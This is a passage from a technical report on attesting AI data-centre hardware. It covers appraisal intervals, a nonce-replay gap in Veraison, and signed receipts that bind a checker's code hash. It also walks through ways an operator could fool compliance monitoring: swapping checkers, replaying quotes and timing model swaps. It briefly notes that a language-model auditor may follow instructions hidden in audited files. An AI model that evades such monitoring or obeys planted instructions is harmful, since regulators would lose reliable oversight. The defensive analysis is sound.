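Appraisal describes the devices at one moment, and they can change a second later. Birkholz and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, so the aim is to keep the evidence recent enough for its purpose. If the node checks every T minutes, a change that lasts until the next check goes unseen for up to T minutes, or T/2 minutes on average if changes happen at random times.

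Targon, a platform that rents out GPUs belonging to anonymous owners, uses an interval of about 72 minutes. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, describe what happens in each round:

1. A validator, one of several independent parties that check the machines, sends a nonce to the confidential VM.
2. The VM collects a report on its GPUs and embeds it in its Intel quote.
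3. The validator forwards the quote to Targon's key broker service, which has Intel Trust Authority verify it.
4. The key broker service checks Intel's signed answer, the VM's measurements and the GPU report.
5. If any check fails, Targon marks the machine as offline and gives it no more work.

On this schedule, an altered machine could keep receiving customers' work for up to 72 minutes, or 36 on average. The design spreads the checking over several validators, but the final decision is still made in one place. Patidar and colleagues treat the validators as untrusted, and they don't list the key broker service among the trusted components, although customers depend on it much as they would on a central node.

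A receipt's lifetime adds a second delay. Suppose the node checks every 72 minutes and each receipt is valid for 90. If a device changes just after a check, the node detects the change after 72 minutes, but a relying party that doesn't ask for a newer receipt could keep using the old one for another 18. A lifetime shorter than the interval would leave periods with no valid receipt. Relying parties that need fresher results therefore need more frequent checks as well as shorter lifetimes. On Cohere's Intel machines, the signed results last only a few minutes.

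A dishonest operator might also change something and change it back. If the node always checks at nine o'clock and then 72 minutes later, the operator can run another model from 9:01 to 10:01 and restore the approved one in time. The node can make this riskier by checking at random times. If checks come independently at an average of one every T minutes, the chance that a change lasting d minutes falls between two checks is

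`e^(-d/T)`

For a one-hour change, this is about 43% when T is 72 minutes and 0.25% when T is 10 minutes. Without the deadline in step 2, the operator could wait for the nonce to arrive, restore the approved model and then answer.

Even frequent checks produce only snapshots, so the claim about the whole night also needs the measured loader's record. With that record, the interval between checks matters mainly for how soon anyone discovers a swap and for changes the loader doesn't record.

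In a much larger data centre, tracking a separate nonce for every device might be inconvenient for the node. Birkholz and colleagues describe an alternative in which a server regularly broadcasts an identifier for the current period and every device includes it in its evidence. This is simpler to manage, but an attacker who delays the broadcast to the node can get old evidence accepted as fresh, so nonces are safer for two servers.

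### A nonce that nobody compared

A nonce protects against old evidence only if the verifier compares the returned nonce with the one it sent. Anton Sokolov (2026) found that part of Project Veraison, an open-source verifier, left out this comparison. In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, he describes creating a quote on a software-emulated TPM and having Veraison appraise several variants of it.

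The verifier handled most of the quotes correctly. It affirmed the good quote and rejected one with a changed measurement and another with an altered byte. But it also affirmed a valid quote saved from an earlier session, because the code for this type of evidence checked the signature and the measurements but not the quote's nonce. An attacker with one good quote could therefore have changed the machine and kept passing, as long as the verifier still used the same key and reference values.

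The omission was easy to miss because each verdict contained the current session's nonce. Veraison's general framework had copied it there without comparing it with the nonce in the quote. Sokolov read the code for five types of evidence and found that this comparison was missing for both TPM types but present for the other three.

Sokolov reported the problem on 28 June and tested a fix that made Veraison reject the replayed quote. A contributor proposed a change to the project on 10 July, and a maintainer approved it. That change makes the quote's nonce available for comparison but doesn't include the policy rule Sokolov used to compare it.

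The auditor in the example should therefore read the node's code and also test the node with evidence that ought to fail, including a saved quote. Attesting the node wouldn't have revealed the gap, because the node's own quote would have correctly shown that it was running the published program.

In Sokolov's tests, Veraison gave the category a value of 33 for the changed measurement, which is only a warning, but marked the device as contraindicated. EAR allows a device's status to be worse than its worst category. A relying party that looked only at the categories would have treated the device more leniently.

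### Existing appraisal services

The builder of a central node doesn't have to write all of this. NVIDIA and Intel run appraisal services, and two open-source projects, Trustee and Veraison, offer software that anyone can run. Trustee, from the Confidential Containers project, combines appraisal with a service that releases keys to machines that pass. Veraison is a Linux Foundation project hosted at the Confidential Computing Consortium.

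| Service | Who runs it | What it appraises | What it signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service | NVIDIA | NVIDIA GPUs | an overall pass or fail, with details for each GPU |
| Intel Trust Authority | Intel | Intel TDX quotes; it normally sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA | one result with Intel's findings and NVIDIA's |
| Trustee | whoever deploys it | several makers' confidential VMs | a result signed with the deployer's key |
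| Veraison | whoever deploys it | several types, including AMD, Arm and TPM evidence | a verdict in the EAR format |

Intel's service comes closest to appraising a whole server, but Intel limits each request to eight GPUs. If servers A and B both had Intel processors, the operator would need a separate result for each server, and the central node would have to combine the results. The central node would also have to appraise the hosts' TPM quotes and run the auditor's checker.

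Using several services makes an outage more likely. If NVIDIA's service is slow or unavailable, Intel's service doesn't issue a result, and the nonce may expire while the request waits. Intel offers a local GPU verifier that avoids some of these delays, but it still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

The services also differ in how they report failure. On Cohere's Intel machines, a mismatch with the policy produces no signed result. That is enough to keep a customer from sending data to the wrong machine, but a regulator couldn't tell whether a missing result meant a failed check or an outage. With EAR, Veraison can sign a negative verdict, which the regulator can keep as evidence.

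A government that doesn't want to depend on a chip maker's online service can run Trustee or Veraison itself, but it would still need the makers' certificates and reference values, and it would have to maintain the software. Fossati and colleagues rate Veraison's main library for producing EAR verdicts as alpha, and the C and Rust libraries as pre-alpha.

### Lucid Computing's Assurance Node

Lucid Computing, a start-up, plans to test a similar central node against professional attackers. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a testbed that starts with two servers of eight H100s each, the same size as the invented data centre. The company has about fifteen employees and closed a $13 million funding round on 4 November, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026).

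The testbed is meant to support three kinds of claim: where computation runs, how the operator uses it, and which model is loaded. The evidence for these claims comes from several sources:

- A control module starts before the host, checks the firmware of other components and signs measurements of power use.
- The processors and GPUs attest the software and the loaded model.
- A programmable network card and a traffic shaper limit and record network activity without keeping the contents.

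The Assurance Node, inside the cluster, compares these signals with a signed description of the job that the operator declared. It then applies the agreed policy and issues a receipt linked to earlier ones.

The power and network measurements are the main addition to the appraisal described above. Unlike an accelerator's report, they may show whether the accelerator is training a model or answering users' requests. According to Lucid's product documentation, its software combines network patterns and power use with evidence about the GPU programs and memory, and requires all four signals to agree. Lucid argues that forging one signal would create a detectable conflict with the others. A capable attacker might try to forge several at once, so the argument needs testing.

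The testbed's host, a government-funded research institute in Europe, will direct that testing. It writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid, and before testing starts the two must agree on rules for publishing the results, including negative ones. The attackers will try to replace firmware, fake attestation and power readings, hide network traffic and tamper with the hardware. Since the institute also runs the cluster, the tests should provide some evidence about an adversary who owns the machines, the case that worries the foreign agency.

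In an 18-month project, Lucid aims to estimate computation from power use to within 10% of H100 benchmarks, and to detect when the GPUs are moved without authorisation or network traffic exceeds the approved limits. It also intends to fix every vulnerability that the tests rate as high or critical.

By early December 2026, Lucid did not appear to have published any results from the testbed, so the Assurance Node is best treated as a design. Lucid says the system isn't good enough to verify a treaty. The company doesn't know how to scale it from two servers to a hundred thousand accelerators, and the system can't detect computation on undeclared machines.

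## Binding the checker's code hash into the signed receipt

Suppose the regulator gets a receipt with the result "true", and the signature verifies against the central node's public key. This tells the regulator which key signed the receipt, but not which program produced the result. The signature would verify whether the auditor's checker had gone through the night's records or someone had replaced it with a one-line program that always returns "true".

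Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, shows that a receipt with a valid signature can still contradict the system's own log. CATP decides whether an AI coding agent may carry out an action, logs the decision and later issues a signed receipt for it. Zhou signed test receipts that contradicted the log, for instance by giving a different decision. The software accepted five kinds of contradiction because it never compared the relevant fields. After Zhou added the comparisons, it rejected the same receipts.

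Existing verifiers rarely document their decisions well enough for an outsider to repeat them. *Who Assures the Verifier?* (2026) audited open-source software that checks European digital identity wallets. The software had plenty of checking logic but no common receipt that recorded the version and configuration behind a decision so that someone else could rerun it.

### Four ways to name the checker

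The simplest way to name the checking code in a receipt is with a text label. EAR, the format for verdicts described earlier, requires every result to identify the verifier. In an example from Fossati and colleagues, the developer field contains Veraison's web address and the build field contains "vts 0.0.1". A label like this helps an engineer find out which release had a bug, but somebody could change the program and keep the label.

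A hash is more precise, because any change to the program changes it. The node could hash the checker and write the result in the receipt, but a dishonest node could run a different program and copy in the approved hash. The signature would prove only that whoever holds the key wrote that hash.

The node's quote, which contains its measurement and a hash of its public key, can show what software holds the signing key. If the relying party knows that this software always hashes a checker before running it, the relying party has good reason to believe the hash in the receipt.

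Another approach is to release the signing key only to approved software. *Sanctorum* (2018) describes a security monitor that manages enclaves, which are small isolated programs. The monitor contains the measurement of one "signing enclave", and only that enclave can fetch the key for signing attestations. Azure's confidential VMs instead use key release to unlock their disks. According to Microsoft's overview of Azure Attestation, the service validates an AMD report and issues a token, which is then used to release the disk keys.

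With key release, the relying party needs only one public key, which can stay the same when the node restarts. But the receipt doesn't show which measurement the releasing party approved. If that party later approves a second program, both programs will sign with the same key.

| Method | What a valid signature shows | How the operator could still name the wrong checker |
|---|---|---|
| Text label | the key's holder wrote the label | keep the label after changing the program |
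| Hash alone | the key's holder wrote the hash | copy in the approved hash |
| Hash, plus a quote for the signing key | software with a known measurement wrote the hash | exploit a flaw in that software or in the processor |
| Key released to approved software | the releasing party approved the software that signed | deceive or take over the releasing party |

A node could combine a quote with key release. If the relying parties don't trust each other, the quote matters more, because each party can check it without relying on whoever releases the keys.

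### The construction in symbols

The node's VM image contains a small program, the node's loader, that receives a checker, runs it and signs the result. Let M be the VM's launch measurement, which covers the loader, and let H be SHA-256. When the node starts, the loader generates a private key sk and a public key pk inside the VM. A relying party sends a nonce n, and the loader requests a quote Q with report data D:

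`D = H(n) || H(pk)`
`Q = Sign_hw(M, D)`

Sign_hw stands for a signature that chains to the processor's maker. The real quote also contains firmware versions and security settings. Each hash is 32 bytes long, so the two hashes fill the 64 bytes of report data.

Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, use this layout on an AMD server. Their system lets organisations that distrust each other run code on their combined data. The organisations first agree on a manifest that states who takes part, which components run and where data may flow. A program in the VM signs the manifest with sk, and each organisation checks the quote and the signature before it sends any data.

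The central node signs receipts in the same way. The i-th receipt, R_i, has a body B_i and a signature:

`B_i = (c, e, p, k, t, H(R_(i-1)))`
`R_i = (B_i, Sign_sk(B_i))`

The body contains:

- c, the claim and its result
- e, the hash of all the evidence the checker read
- p, the hash of the appraisal policy
- k, the hash of the checker, which is the receipt's code hash
- t, the time
- the hash of the previous receipt, or an agreed starting value for the first one

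The relying party needs both the quote and the receipt, because only the quote contains M and only the receipt contains k. The quote also contains the hash of pk, so it shows that software with measurement M presented pk as its key. The receipt shows that the holder of the matching private key recorded k.

If the checker is part of the node's own image, M already covers it, and k is only a convenient name. Loading it separately lets the auditor update the checker without restarting the node and lets one node serve several auditors. On an Intel machine, the loader could also extend RTMR3 with k so that later quotes would cover the checker, but AMD's report has no register for this.

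Each receipt includes a hash of the one before, so the regulator can detect gaps. If it has receipt 41 and then gets receipt 43, the hash in 43 won't match receipt 41. The regulator can't tell from these hashes whether someone has withheld the newest receipts, which is one reason to publish receipts in a log.

A designer can also tie the key to a single session. In *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), a language model inside a TEE answers true-or-false questions about somebody's private files. The quote covers the auditing program's measurement, its public key and a ticket signed by the files' owner. The ticket contains a nonce, the time and limits on the number of questions. A key from one session doesn't work in another, but every session needs a new quote.

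### What the relying party checks, in order

The regulator should record the values it expects for the node's software (M\*), the checker (k\*) and the policy (p\*) before it sees any receipt. If the operator supplied these values along with the receipt, they would always match. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), which proposes receipts for auditing what customers pay for language models, likewise has the auditor check each attestation quote against a program measurement registered in advance.

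The regulator checks the node as described earlier, once for each signing key. It sends n, verifies the quote, compares the two halves of the report data with H(n) and H(pk), compares M with M\*, and stores pk.

It then does the following for each receipt:

1. It verifies the signature with the stored key.
2. It confirms that every required field is present.
3. It compares k with k\* and p with p\*.
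4. It checks that the receipt is recent enough and that the hash of the previous receipt matches the last one it holds.
5. It checks that the claim covers the right devices and hours, and reads the result.

The regulator's software checks the signature before interpreting the fields because an attacker might have written them. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) requires the same order for a related kind of receipt. Step 2 is necessary because an older program that ignores unfamiliar EAR fields would accept a receipt without a code hash.

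The list has no check of the evidence hash e because the regulator doesn't have the raw evidence. The regulator should still keep e. If a court later orders the operator to hand over the night's reports and logs, the regulator can hash them to confirm that they are the ones the checker read. It can also rerun the checker on them to see whether the result is the same.

All five relying parties can use the same receipts, but each should request its own quote. As Tsyrulnikov points out, a nonce shows freshness only to the party that issued it. The insurer can't tell whether the nonce in the regulator's quote was new.

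### One receipt and one changed line

Suppose that at 02:10 somebody loaded an unapproved model on server B and ran it for 40 minutes. The measured loader on server B recorded this. The auditor's checker goes through the records and contains the line

`if entry.model != APPROVED: return False`

so it returns "false". The operator would prefer a different result and changes the line to

`if entry.model != APPROVED and entry.minutes > 60: return False`

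This version ignores any model that ran for an hour or less. The operator loads this version into the genuine central node and gets a second receipt. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four digits.

| Field | Receipt from the auditor's checker | Receipt from the changed checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | only the approved model ran on A1–A8 and B1–B8, 21:00 to 09:00 | the same |
| Result | false | true |
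| Evidence hash | b27d | b27d |
| Policy hash | 91ce | 91ce |
| Checker hash | 3a84 | d06f |
| Time | 09:04 | 09:31 |
| Previous receipt | e650 | 7c19 |

The operator sends the regulator only the second receipt. It comes from the real node, so its signature verifies. The node's quote and measurement are valid, and the policy hash matches. The regulator then compares d06f with the expected 3a84 and rejects the receipt at step 3.

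Step 4 would also have shown that the regulator was missing a receipt. The last receipt the regulator holds has the hash e650, but this one follows a receipt with the hash 7c19. The regulator has never seen that receipt, which has the result "false".

The operator could try other ways of getting the approved hash into a receipt with the result "true":

| What the operator does | Why it fails |
|---|---|
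| Edits the checker hash in the signed receipt | the signature no longer verifies |
| Changes the node's loader to write 3a84 for any program | the launch measurement no longer equals M\* |
| Signs a receipt outside the VM with a new key | the regulator's stored key doesn't verify it |
| Removes the 02:10 entry and runs the auditor's checker | the log no longer reproduces the register in server B's quote |

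If the receipt had identified the checker by a text label, the changed checker would have been accepted at once, because the operator could have kept the label "checker 1.4". If the regulator's software compared only the first four digits of the hash, the operator could keep adding spaces to the program until those digits matched, which would take about 65,000 attempts. The software should compare all 64 digits.

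Even harmless changes to the code change its hash. If the auditor corrects a spelling mistake in an error message, relying parties will reject new receipts until they accept the new hash. The auditor therefore has to send the new hash to all five parties before the node starts using the new version. The parties also need a way to find out what the program with that hash does, such as published source code and a build they can reproduce.

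### The premises behind a code hash

The regulator wants to conclude that the program with hash k reached result c from evidence e under policy p. This follows from a valid quote and receipt if five premises hold:

1. The processor signs only true quotes.
2. Only software with measurement M can use sk.
3. That software hashes the checker and then runs exactly what it hashed.
4. Nothing except the checker, the policy and the evidence affects the result.
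5. Nobody can forge a signature or find two different inputs with the same hash.

An owner with physical access to the server may be able to attack the first premise. The other premises depend mainly on how the node's builder writes the software.

#### The key stays with the signer

As with attested connections, the quote doesn't show where sk came from or who has a copy. A badly written image could import the key from the host or include it in a backup. The regulator or someone it trusts has to read the code with measurement M and confirm that it generates the key inside the VM and never exports it. Thijsman and colleagues keep their system's key in an in-memory file system, so the key disappears when the VM shuts down.

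The checker must also have no access to the signing key. Otherwise, the operator's changed checker could have read sk and signed a receipt with the hash 3a84, which would defeat the construction even though the key never left the VM. The loader should therefore run the checker in a sandbox that has no access to the loader's memory.

Tsyrulnikov adds that a receipt-signing key should sign nothing else. If the node also used the key to open network connections, an attacker might trick the node into signing a message that someone could also read as a receipt.

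Another problem is that M is the same for every running copy of a program. The operator could start two nodes from the same image, each with its own key and a valid quote, and give them different evidence. It could then show one series of receipts to the regulator and another to the foreign agency. *SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) addresses the general problem with "singleton" enclaves, which a verifier can tell apart from other copies of the same program. The five relying parties could also just compare their stored public keys.

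#### The loader runs what it hashed

As with the model weights, the node's loader has to run the same copy of the checker that it hashed, because the host could change the file between two reads.

The processor may not run the hashed bytes directly. If the checker is in a portable format such as WebAssembly, the node first compiles it into instructions for its own processor. A faulty compiler could change what the checker does without changing k. The image that M covers must therefore include the compiler and the sandbox, and whoever reviews the image has to decide whether to trust them.

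#### The receipt covers the policy and the inputs

If the operator added the unapproved model to the list of allowed models, the auditor's checker would return "true" and k would still be 3a84. Only p would change, which is why the policy needs its own hash.

The node also has to hash the policy it actually used. If it reread the policy file when signing, someone could have changed the file in between. CATP records the policy's hash with each decision and later copies that hash into the receipt.

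Evidence can lose information before the node hashes it. Zhou found that one of CATP's adapters joined a command's arguments with spaces. A command with the two arguments "night" and "log" would give the same record, and so the same hash, as a command with the single argument "night log". A program can avoid this by writing each item's length before the item.

If the checker requests its evidence piece by piece, the node can hash the whole exchange. In Rowstron's system, the files' owner first commits to a hash of all the files, and both sides then keep a running hash:

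`H_0 = H(files || ticket)`
`H_i = H(H_(i-1) || request_i || answer_i)`

The last value depends on every request, every answer and their order, so the owner can't later claim to have shown the auditor a different version of a file.

Clock readings and random numbers are easily overlooked inputs that could make a checker give different results on the same evidence. The auditor should have the node record these values in the evidence so that others can repeat the verdict.

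Evidence bound to the receipt can still be false. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes trusted computers that can certify that an output came from running a particular program on a particular input. Such a computer can also establish that a weather report came from a certain website, but not that it is raining. Similarly, e identifies the log from server B, but whether the log is complete depends on the measured loader that wrote it.

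#### Nobody can find a collision

How hard it is to fake a code hash depends on who writes the checker. If the auditor writes it, the operator has to find another program with the same hash, which should take about 2^256 attempts for SHA-256. If the operator may propose a checker for the auditor to approve, it can generate many versions of a harmless program and a harmful one, then look for a harmless version and a harmful version with the same hash. That should take about 2^128 attempts, or about 11 billion years at 10^21 attempts per second.

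These estimates assume that nobody has found a weakness in SHA-256. Researchers have produced collisions for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so neither is suitable for a code hash. A receipt should name its hash function and allow no other, so that an attacker can't switch to a weaker one.

### When a measured interpreter runs an unmeasured script

Suppose the auditor writes the checker in Python. As with the administrator's script on server A, a hash of the interpreter alone wouldn't cover the script it runs. The auditor's script and a script that just prints "true" would give the same k.

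Gregor and colleagues demonstrated this type of attack on existing systems for Intel's SGX enclaves. Someone can start a correctly measured interpreter and then have it load other code. The attestation still passes, and the owner may send its secrets to the wrong program. Gregor and colleagues conclude that a measurement must be fresh and complete, covering everything that might determine the program's behaviour. Their solution, which also measures the file system and the secrets the enclave receives, had an overhead of 1.03% to 13.2% in tests with real applications.

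For the Python checker, the loader could compute

`k = H(H(interpreter) || H(script) || H(libraries) || H(settings))`

and refuse to run anything whose parts it hasn't hashed. The script must also have no way to download more code or to run text from the evidence as if it were code. A compiled checker with no access to the network or to other files would be easier to review.

2cVM also allows code to be added after launch. In the prototype, the program in charge checks the interfaces a new component requests against those the manifest allows. This limits what the component can do but doesn't identify its code, because two very different components can request the same interfaces. For the auditor's purpose, the manifest would have to contain each component's hash, and the program would have to check the new component's hash against it.

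Binding the checker is harder when it uses a language model. In one mode of Rowstron's system, a small model runs inside the TEE. In the other, the measured program sends its questions to an outside model such as Gemini or GPT, which the provider could change without changing the measurement. In the prototype, the party under audit also supplies the access key for the model it wants the auditor to use.

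Even a measured model may follow instructions that the audited party has hidden in its files. Rowstron doesn't see a practical way to keep such instructions out, and relies on the hashed transcript to preserve proof of them. The result might then be false even though the code hash is correct. A checker that compares model hashes, like the one in the example, doesn't have this weakness.

### AIR receipts are evidence

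Tsyrulnikov's AIR is an IETF draft for receipts from AI services. The program that runs the model signs one receipt for each request it answers. The receipt contains hashes of the model, the request, the response and the machine's quote, along with the measurements from that quote.

In RFC 9334's terms, an AIR receipt is evidence, because the attester makes it about itself, while the central node's receipt is an attestation result. An AIR receipt could carry a valid signature even though the quote behind it showed that debugging was on, so someone still has to appraise the quote. Tsyrulnikov suggests using EAR to record the verdict.

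The draft is useful for designing other receipts because it sorts every field by how a relying party can check it.

| Fields | How a relying party can check them |
|---|---|
| Model name and version, policy version, time | it can't; these are the signing program's own statements |
| Hashes of the model, request and response | by comparing them with files it already holds |
| Hash of the quote, and the measurements | by obtaining and verifying the quote |

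Without a quote for the signing key, a checker's hash in a receipt would be in the first group. The quote, together with a review of the software it measures, gives the relying party an independent reason to believe the hash.

Each AIR receipt has a field, which nobody can check, that marks the program as being in "production" or "evaluation" mode. AIR lets a relying party reject a receipt because it is marked "evaluation", but not trust one because it is marked "production". EAR's build label could be used the same way. The regulator might reject any receipt labelled with a version known to be faulty, without relying on the label for anything else.

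Tsyrulnikov also warns about missing measurements. On Intel machines, AIR makes RTMR2 and RTMR3 optional, although these registers may be the ones that identify the application. A program could leave them out and still produce a well-formed receipt in which every measurement matches the quote. Relying parties must therefore require the registers that identify the application.

On an Intel machine, AIR binds the signing key by filling the report data with a single SHA-512 hash. The hash covers seven items, including the signing key, the nonce, the key for the network connection and a label that keeps this hash from being mistaken for one with another purpose. It binds more items than 2cVM's two hashes, but the relying party needs all seven to recompute it. With 2cVM's layout, the relying party can check the key and the nonce separately.

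The two servers could issue AIR receipts showing which model hash the server recorded for each answer, and the central node could include these receipts in its evidence. The receipts wouldn't support the word "only" in the operator's claim, because the operator could withhold receipts or run a model that issues none. The current version of AIR also covers only one quote per receipt and excludes accelerators, so it couldn't replace the node's appraisal of all twenty attesters.

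### TrustMee puts the checker's hash in the result

Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, come closer to the central node's receipt. Ordinary verifiers need separate code for each type of device. Trustee, the open-source verifier that TrustMee extends, has eleven such pieces of code, and a bug in one could compromise the verdicts on all devices. With TrustMee, the attester instead names a WebAssembly program, called a component, that can check its evidence. The verifier then:

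1. hashes the component and looks for a signature on it
2. runs it in a sandbox, with limits on computing time and network access
3. compares the claims it returns with the policy and reference values
4. signs a result in the EAR format, including the component's hash and, if it has a signature, the signer's public key

TrustMee lets the attester choose the program, called a component, that checks its evidence. This can work because TrustMee's own software computes the component's hash, so the component can't misreport its identity. A malicious component could still falsely report that a piece of evidence came from a genuine Intel machine. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues therefore require the verifier to choose its policy without using anything the component reports, and the policy must state which components it accepts.

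A policy can name either one component's hash or a signer whose components it accepts. If it names the auditor as signer, the auditor could update the checker without sending everyone a new hash. But the operator could submit last year's version, which the auditor also signed and which may have a known bug. TrustMee puts an expiry date on signatures to limit this risk, and the verifier can also check whether the signer has revoked a component. If the policy names one hash, an older version fails immediately. The foreign agency would probably prefer the hash, while the insurer might accept the signer.

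TrustMee assumes that the attacker doesn't control the verifier's machine. If the attacker did, the component's hash would be no more trustworthy than one the signer had simply written in. The central node could avoid this problem by running TrustMee in a confidential VM with a quote for its signing key. The sandbox would also prevent the checker from accessing that key.

TrustMee adds little delay. For AMD evidence, it took less than 3 milliseconds longer than Trustee when the host accelerated the cryptography. For Intel's TDX and SGX, it took about as long as Trustee once the component was in memory. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues wrote components for these three technologies and for two kinds of software evidence, but none of the five checks NVIDIA's GPU reports, so the node's builder would have to write that component. TrustMee also can't detect mistakes in an approved component.

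### Azure Attestation's signing certificates

Microsoft's Azure Attestation, a large commercial service, lets customers check the verifier itself. It appraises evidence from TPMs, enclaves and confidential VMs, then signs a token with its findings. According to Microsoft's overview and FAQ, the certificates for the signing keys include a quote from the SGX enclave in which the service runs.

The quote matters because the certificates are self-signed, and anyone can make a self-signed certificate. Without the quote, a customer trusts the certificate because it came from Microsoft's web address. Sample code from Microsoft shows how to check the quote:

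1. Look for an SGX quote in the signing certificate.
2. Verify the quote.
3. Hash the public key that signed the token and compare the hash with the quote's report data.

This links the key to the enclave in the same way as the node's construction does. The certificate has no nonce from the customer, so the quote doesn't show that the enclave is running now.

The documentation does not make clear whether every certificate contains a quote. In the sample code's description, these steps apply "if" the service is running in an SGX enclave, and according to the overview, the service may use an AMD confidential VM instead. A relying party that needs this assurance should check every certificate for a quote and treat a missing one as a failure.

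Microsoft's documentation also tells customers to compare a value called MRSIGNER, which it describes as a code measurement. Gregor and colleagues explain that MRSIGNER identifies whoever signed an enclave's code, while a separate value, MRENCLAVE, is the hash of the enclave's contents. If Microsoft changed one line of the service and signed it with the same key, MRSIGNER would stay the same. A customer who follows the instructions learns that Microsoft approved the program, but not which version produced the token.

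SGX quotes contain both MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER, so a customer could record MRENCLAVE and notice when it changes. To interpret the change, the customer would need a list of approved values and a way to review the code behind them. Customers have to ask Microsoft's support staff even for the expected MRSIGNER. Microsoft gives two months' notice before replacing that value and accepts the old one for one more month.

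The tokens do bind the evidence. One of Microsoft's *Examples of an attestation token* contains the SHA-256 hash of the quote that the service evaluated, which serves the same purpose as e in the node's receipt. Tokens are valid for eight hours, which customers can't change. The foreign agency could use such a token to confirm that an enclave signed by Microsoft had appraised a particular quote. To identify the checking code, it would also need Microsoft to publish an MRENCLAVE value for each release.

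## Published builds and append-only logs

When the regulator finds the hash 3a84 in a receipt, it knows that the node ran the auditor's checker, but not whether that checker checks properly. If the regulator had recorded the hash of a program that always returned "true" as its expected value, that program's receipts would pass every check. Somebody therefore has to connect the hash to code that people have read.

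### From source code to an accepted hash

Programmers write source code, and a build turns it into the binary that the node hashes and runs. Getting from a hash to a reason for trusting the program takes four steps:

1. The auditor publishes the source code or, if it is confidential, deposits it in escrow with someone the auditor doesn't control.
2. Somebody else builds the source and gets a binary with the same hash.
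3. A reviewer reads the source and signs a statement that names the hash.
4. The relying party adds the hash to its own list of accepted values.

Step 2 can fail even if everyone is honest. Some build tools insert the current time or a folder name into the binary, and a slightly different version of a library changes it too. A reproducible build removes these differences, so the same source, tools and settings always produce the same bytes. The auditor has to publish the tools and settings as well, partly because a compromised compiler can insert code that isn't in the source.

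If a build is too hard to reproduce, a confidential VM can run it and sign a statement linking the source's hash to the binary's hash. With this attested build, the regulator relies on the processor and the VM's build image instead of repeating the build.

Step 3 takes the most work. When NCC Group (2025) reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, which runs AI features for phones in the cloud, it spent 21 person-days on the architecture, 20 on the attested connections and 44 on other components, including the system's log. The auditor's checker would be much smaller than that system. But the regulator also relies on the node's VM image, which includes a kernel, a loader and a sandbox, and the expected value M\* for that image needs the same four steps.

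A vendor's label can leave it unclear which steps have been taken. Phala, which offers confidential computing for AI, says its "serving software known good" claim means that the software maps either to reviewed source or to build provenance, a record of how it was built. Provenance alone wouldn't show that anyone had read the code.

The list in step 4 can be a file on the regulator's computer. Lit Protocol describes a public version, in which a program on a blockchain holds the list of accepted operating-system images. Everyone can see this list, but whoever controls the program can change the list for all its users at once, so the foreign agency would probably keep its own list.

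### Logging every release

Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (2023), argue that users of a cloud service can't realistically follow these steps before every release. Reviews miss critical flaws in code, protocols and even standards, some of which people find only many years after first use. Cloud services also commonly change every week, sometimes urgently to fix a security hole. If every user had to finish a review first, the fix would arrive too late.

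One solution is to record every release in a public log. The provider signs a claim that endorses the new binary's hash. A transparency service, which runs in TEEs, checks the claim against its policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a log proof. Before sending data, the user's software checks that the machine's quote, the provider's claim and the log proof all contain the same hash. If somebody later suspects the service, an auditor can find out which code ran and who endorsed it. Only a few organisations need to audit the service, because all users share the same log.

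The policy can also prevent some mistakes. It might require version numbers to increase, an authorised manager to sign each source release, or the builder to store the source and binary where auditors can get them. For complicated checks, the service can rely on a separate TEE that runs the check and attests to the result.

The prototype had about 3,500 lines of C++ and could register 1,550 claims per second. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues used it to build and record releases of several existing projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL. They had to change only a few lines of each project's build configuration.

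The argument depends on deterrence, which should work well on a company that needs customers next year but less well in an agreement between states, where one successful deception might be worth the later embarrassment. The auditor's checker is also small and rarely changes, so the five relying parties could review it before accepting it and use the log as extra protection. The node's VM image, which gets frequent security fixes, is closer to the case Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe.

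### Eight entries and three sibling hashes

A relying party shouldn't have to download a log with millions of entries to check one of them. Many logs therefore use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. Suppose a log has eight entries, e0 to e7, and e5 is the auditor's endorsement of checker 3a84. The log's operator hashes each entry to get h0 to h7, and then computes

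`h01 = H(h0 || h1)`, `h23 = H(h2 || h3)`, `h45 = H(h4 || h5)`, `h67 = H(h6 || h7)`
`h0123 = H(h01 || h23)`, `h4567 = H(h45 || h67)`
`root = H(h0123 || h4567)`

and signs the root. The proof that e5 is in the log, called an inclusion proof, consists of its position and three sibling hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. The regulator hashes e5 itself and combines the result with each sibling in turn:

`h45 = H(h4 || h5)`
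`h4567 = H(h45 || h67)`
`root = H(h0123 || h4567)`

If the operator's signature verifies for this root, e5 is in the log. Changing e5 would change the root, and nobody knows a feasible way to find other siblings that restore the original root. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Real logs also put different prefixes before entries and pairs of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

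The signature should cover the root that the regulator computed. Steele, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, recommend leaving the root out of the message, because a carelessly written program might otherwise verify the signature on one root while the sibling hashes produce another.

A consistency proof shows that a log is append-only by linking an older root to a newer one. An inclusion proof can't show this, since the operator could rewrite an old entry and sign a new root. Suppose the regulator kept h0123, the root from when the log had four entries. The operator now sends h4567, and the regulator checks that the two together give the new root. If the operator had altered e2 in the meantime, combining the old h0123 with h4567 would not give the new root. In an example from Steele and colleagues, a log grows from 20 entries to 104, and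 the consistency proof needs six hashes.

### Secret builds and unread builds

Suppose a government orders the auditor to sign a second checker, with hash 77b0, which ignores one particular model. The auditor describes it as a security update, and the operator uses it only for receipts to the foreign agency. If the agency accepts any checker the auditor has signed, it will accept 77b0, and no other party will see that hash.

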